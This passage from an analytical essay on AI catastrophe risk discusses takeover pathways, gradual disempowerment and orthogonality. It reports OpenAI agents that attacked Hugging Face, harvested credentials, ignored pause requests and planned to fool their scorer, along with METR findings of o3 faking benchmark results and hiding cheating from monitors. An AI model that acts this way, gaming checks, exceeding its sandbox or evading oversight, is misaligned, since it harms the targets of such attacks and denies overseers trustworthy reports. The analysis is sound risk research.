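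Most of the tasks the agents discussed may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 93% came from a group of 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon found another way to work out the secret strings, but they expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. So they tried to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer checked only the string, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

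One interpretation is that the agents kept working together toward an end that nobody intended. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and some refused to take part. The agents also collected passwords and access that might be useful later, a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence would predict.

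LeCun blames the people who set up the test. In an interview reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed".

He has a good case about the safeguards. OpenAI admits that it did not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning during these tests, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make such attacks over a hundred times less likely.

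But the agents were not doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, because their instructions limited them to one flaw. LeCun could reply that they were still trying to pass the test, which is loosely what OpenAI wanted. That reply does little to answer Carlsmith's argument, which is about systems that seek power in ways nobody intended while pursuing the objectives they have. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. This may help explain why the agents tried to get out, which bad containment allowed them to do.

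Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was.

In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to falsify their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Their poor concealment is therefore weak evidence of how well such agents could hide from people if they tried. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while it is still fairly harmless. One of the investigators was less confident, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this incident might be the last such warning.

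### Misuse by people

People can make up for many of an AI system's limits when they direct it. A criminal can choose the target, notice when a plan overlooks something obvious and restart an agent that has lost track of its task. Unsteady agency therefore prevents very little misuse, while weak planning and missing common sense mostly slow it down. Poor grounding would prevent misuse only if the system misunderstood the technical problem, and the cyber results suggest that we can no longer rely on such misunderstandings to prevent misuse on computers.

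AI-assisted cyberattacks already do damage. One hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, where some online services were down for days. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of such attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

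Safeguards on the best models won't prevent all of this, because some developers publish their models' weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two such models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, so weak planning may still stop some unsupervised attacks.

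Most attacks of this kind would be severe but not existential. Misuse could cause extinction if an AI system helped someone make a weapon that killed nearly everyone, such as an engineered virus. Very few people want that, and anyone who did would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

A small group might instead use AI to seize power permanently. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI systems could replace them. Unsteady agency would be an obstacle here, because a dictator couldn't rely on systems that interpreted the same order differently from one day to the next.

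### Accidents in critical systems

Once people have put AI in charge of a system, each of the four limits makes an accident more likely. A small example occurred a week before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working, apparently as a side effect of what they were trying to do.

Common sense can prevent a catastrophic accident. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An automated system that passed the warning on without checking whether it was plausible could have contributed to a nuclear war, even with no goal of its own.

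The limits do protect people indirectly if operators decide not to install AI because of them. But operators have to notice the limits first, and a system that performs well for two years may still fail in a new situation.

An accident at a power station or in a water supply could kill many people, but it would usually affect one region, and people elsewhere could send help and change the design. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, but it is uncertain whether a large nuclear war would permanently end humanity's prospects, because survivors might rebuild.

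### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an attack or an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. AI could gradually remove that need.

1. Companies replace workers with AI systems that do the same work more cheaply.
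2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI-run businesses and less on taxes from wages, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
3. Those who control the businesses use their wealth, and AI systems, to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for everyone else to reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues think a catastrophe could happen without any single transformative advance in AI or any hostile system. It would have no single culprit or decisive moment, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the prevention outside AI development, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are still met.

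Unsteady agency would do little to block gradual disempowerment, since no AI system has to keep a secret aim or even have a view about power. Poor grounding and weak planning would matter only if they made AI worse at its jobs. Missing common sense and unreliable execution are much stronger barriers, because companies will keep employing people for as long as AI can't do their work. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires broader competence than a cyberattack does. The critics' point about slow adoption is also strongest for this scenario.

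A permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe under this report's definition, though perhaps not under Cappelen and colleagues' stricter one.

The argument is weakest on permanence, since people would have decades to change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. Mass unemployment could easily interrupt it, since people without wages buy less and might vote for governments that restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that countries and companies that held back would fall behind. Such competition is a serious obstacle to restraint, but governments have sometimes overcome similar pressure, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

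### Does a takeover need physical skill?

Robots still struggle outside places that engineers have prepared for them, but a system trying to take control might not need them. Generals and company directors rarely do physical work themselves. A system with money and access to computers could hire, deceive or threaten people, and send commands to machines already connected to a network. Claude Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower shows that models can attack industrial controls, at least in a simulation without defenders.

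The agents at OpenAI tried acting through people on a very small scale. Some asked the owners of private datasets on Hugging Face for access, and a few received it. They also discussed emailing one owner through a system they had broken into, but another agent rejected the idea as a kind of manipulation. These requests were simple and didn't test whether an agent could direct people who had reason to be suspicious.

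AI systems' dependence on human workers makes extinction harder to bring about. The systems need electricity and chips, and people maintain the power stations and build the chip factories. A system that killed everyone before robots could do that work would soon stop running, so one that planned well would have a strong reason to wait. A system that planned badly might not wait, but it would be less likely to succeed.

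An AI system's physical weakness protects people less well against a loss of control than against extinction. For most of history, rulers have depended on the labour of the people they governed, so a system that needed human workers could still control them. Those workers would have some power because they could strike or sabotage equipment, but they would have to know that they were working for an AI system and act together. Physical weakness is therefore a reason to expect extinction to come later than a loss of control, if at all, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge.

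### Friction, delay and resistance

Critics can reply that plans which look feasible go wrong in practice. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. An AI attempting a takeover would face late deliveries, suspicious bank clerks and partners who changed their minds, as well as people deliberately trying to stop it.

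The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran into many problems. The site rejected some of them as bots, and many of their requests went unanswered. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The attack failed to achieve the agents' goal, but it did compromise a real company.

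Friction matters more the longer a plan takes. Suppose people have a 5% chance of discovering a hidden plan in any given week. A one-week plan would stay hidden 95% of the time, but a year-long plan only about 7% of the time (0.95⁵²). This is a strong reason to doubt scenarios in which a system secretly builds factories or an army, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system could do great damage in a 15-hour attack, roughly as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy.

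People also have to notice a problem and respond to it. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. On the same day, agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A company with more monitoring would probably have reacted sooner, and OpenAI says it now would.

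Gradual disempowerment would meet less of this resistance, because each step would have willing participants. A company that replaces its accounts department with AI expects to save money, and its competitors are more likely to copy it than to raise the alarm.

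## Would common sense make a powerful system safe?

Nick Bostrom's best-known example of an AI catastrophe is a superintelligent system that turns the world and everyone in it into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Critics think the story contradicts itself. They argue that the system would have to outwit engineers and governments to defeat humanity, and that a system that understood people well enough to do so would also know that nobody had meant this.

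A model can be excellent at attacking networks and still fail at everyday questions, which weakens the first half of this dilemma. But taking over against resistance would probably require a lot of common sense about people, so the second half matters a lot.

### Do values come with intelligence?

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that is asked to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate the human population. She argues that human intelligence is an integrated whole, whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. In her view, a machine with general intelligence would likewise develop its objectives as part of human society, and common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She acknowledges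 that she can't prove this. She expressed a similar view in the 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote.

Mitchell thinks a system couldn't be generally intelligent without something like human values, which is a stronger claim than that a clever system would know what people meant. People are the only example of general intelligence so far, and in people intelligence and values do develop together. But one example can't show that they must, and even among people, some have much more of one kind of common sense than another. "Common sense" can mean knowing how people will react or caring whether they get hurt. A successful con artist has much more of the first than the second. He understands what his victims hope for and what would make them suspicious, and uses that knowledge to rob them.

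### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more formal objection. They reduce the usual argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes asking whether a task is worth doing. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways of reaching a given goal. If the word's meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

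Müller and Cannon use the example of an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it must consider the world beyond the board. They ask why it would then be unable to think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". People can have that thought and change their goals because of it. Müller and Cannon still believe that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

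The second premise is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and so would not stay intelligent for long.

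The orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The objection is fair. An engineer could build a car that only turns left, but that possibility doesn't show how common such cars are.

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), argues that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A paperclip maximizer could consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would almost always keep its own. An exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal.

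Häggström allows that this reasoning would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that morality is objective, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He doubts that all three are true, but thinks the possibility lowers the risk somewhat. Even if they were true, people might not be safe. If objective morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

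Häggström's reply works best for a system with one fixed final goal. Current models behave too inconsistently to fit that description well. A system with several competing aims might well revise them on reflection, as Müller and Cannon expect. But it wouldn't necessarily move closer to what people want, since people who reflect carefully on their values reach very different conclusions.

Müller and Cannon's objection also matters less than it seems, because the risk argument doesn't need a premise as strong as the orthogonality thesis. If only one in ten of the goals that training is likely to produce conflicted badly with human interests, the thesis could be false and the risk still serious. Carlsmith's six premises require a system that can predict the results of gaining power and that may seek power in ways nobody intended, but none of them requires the thesis.

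### Understanding an aim and sharing it

The standard reply to the critics' dilemma is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the building explodes and throws her out. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says his argument was about what an AI would want, not what it could understand. A cleverer pump might know that the user wanted the mother alive, but it would still aim only to get her far from the building.

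In the early 2010s, people who gave this reply often imagined that programmers would write a goal into a simple program, which would then improve itself. By the time the program understood what the programmers had meant, it would already have the wrong goal and no reason to replace it. Language models instead learn a great deal about what people mean from text before developers train them to follow instructions, which removes much of this difficulty. But training still has to make the model act on its understanding, and it can only reward behaviour that someone or something has scored.

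A model's motives may also come partly from the same text as its understanding. Bostrom thought that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, and a model that learns from human writing could inherit human motives too, though less exactly. This gives Mitchell's argument more support than it had in 2019. However, human writing also describes fraudsters and tyrants, and a model that predicts text well must be able to predict what they would say.

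Further training then strengthens some tendencies over others, sometimes by accident. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "nerdy" personality, which had scored answers higher for mentioning such creatures. The habit was harmless, but it shows that a model can learn to talk like a person and still acquire a preference that nobody meant to give it.

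### Cheating on tests

On most tasks, a model gets the best score by doing what the user wants, so it's hard to tell whether it is pursuing the score or the user's goal. A test can separate the two if a model can score well without doing what the user wants. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that nobody intended. OpenAI's boat-racing agent did this, but it had no concept of a race.

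METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that seem able to tell when they are not doing what the user intended. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the model wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated. It also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

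METR also tried adding different instructions to a task about making a training script run faster, with 20 attempts for each version.

| Added instruction | Attempts in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

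With so few attempts, the differences between the rows could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to do its tasks, although they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Some evidence counts against explaining o3's cheating as a lapse of common sense. A critic could offer that explanation because o3 recognised the problem only when METR asked about it, and models often fail to use what they know, as the car wash question showed. But the instructions not to cheat had reminded o3 in advance. Some OpenAI models also discussed how to "circumvent" a check before doing it, in reasoning they wrote during training, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted beforehand that the attack was unethical or outside their task.

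Some cheating probably does come from bad judgment. On other tasks, o3 reliably claimed that its exploit was what the user wanted, and METR thinks models may treat some tests as games that reward unconventional solutions. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

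Some models also cheat more than others. In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a set of small experiments published on LessWrong, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Later evidence

Rogero wrote his 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, so he may have looked harder for evidence of cheating than for evidence against it. According to the review, METR found early that year that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. But studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Two found that they generally do, though each found exceptions among one developer's models, and another found the opposite. Greater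 capability has therefore not reliably stopped cheating or made it more frequent.

Another study in the review tests more directly what a model is aiming at. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to assume different things about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Better knowledge of what users want would not correct that preference, because the model already had information about what both sides wanted.

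Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat in training, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, though researchers don't fully understand why. Perhaps a model that cheats when cheating is forbidden learns to act like the rule-breakers in human writing, while one that has permission does not. If so, Mitchell is right that a model's values are connected to its understanding of people, but that connection can make its behaviour worse as well as better.

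### What ordinary good behaviour shows

Models usually interpret instructions sensibly. METR found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on its general set of software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks where the model could often see the whole scoring program. Transluce, a research organisation, found severe cases of models overstating success or evading review in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it studied.

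Critics of the older risk arguments say that these models not only understand what people want but usually do it, so anyone who expected that to be very hard should now be more optimistic. Defenders reply that they always expected understanding to be the easy part, and that good behaviour proves little where it also earns the highest score, just as a builder who cares only about passing inspection will work as well as one who cares about the client wherever the inspector looks.

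The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary requests. A current model asked to reduce carbon dioxide would be very unlikely to take this as a request to kill everyone, and the low rates of cheating are some evidence that developers can train models to follow an instruction's intended meaning. But a powerful system would also face situations where its developers couldn't check the result, and the cheating experiments are better evidence about those situations than everyday conversations are.

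METR considers the cheating it saw fairly harmless, mostly because it was obvious. It warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A model with more common sense about people would also be better at hiding its cheating.

### Which failures would remain?

Better common sense should prevent disasters that begin with a misread instruction. It would also help a system that shared its users' goals notice when a request had consequences they hadn't thought of, and ask before going ahead. But it would not stop a system that knowingly pursued a different goal, and it could help that system hide its intentions and anticipate how people would respond. The second half of the critics' dilemma therefore applies only to the version of the paperclip story in which the machine misunderstands its instructions.

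Common sense makes the third premise in Carlsmith's estimate, about the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, less likely, and the fifth, about permanent disempowerment, more likely. If the third fell from 40% to 30% and the fifth rose from 40% to 60%, his total would rise slightly, from 5.1% to 5.8%. If the third fell to 20%, with the fifth still at 60%, the total would drop to 3.9%. The result depends on how much of the difficulty in the third premise comes from misunderstanding. Some models cheat even after clear instructions not to, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty comes from something else.
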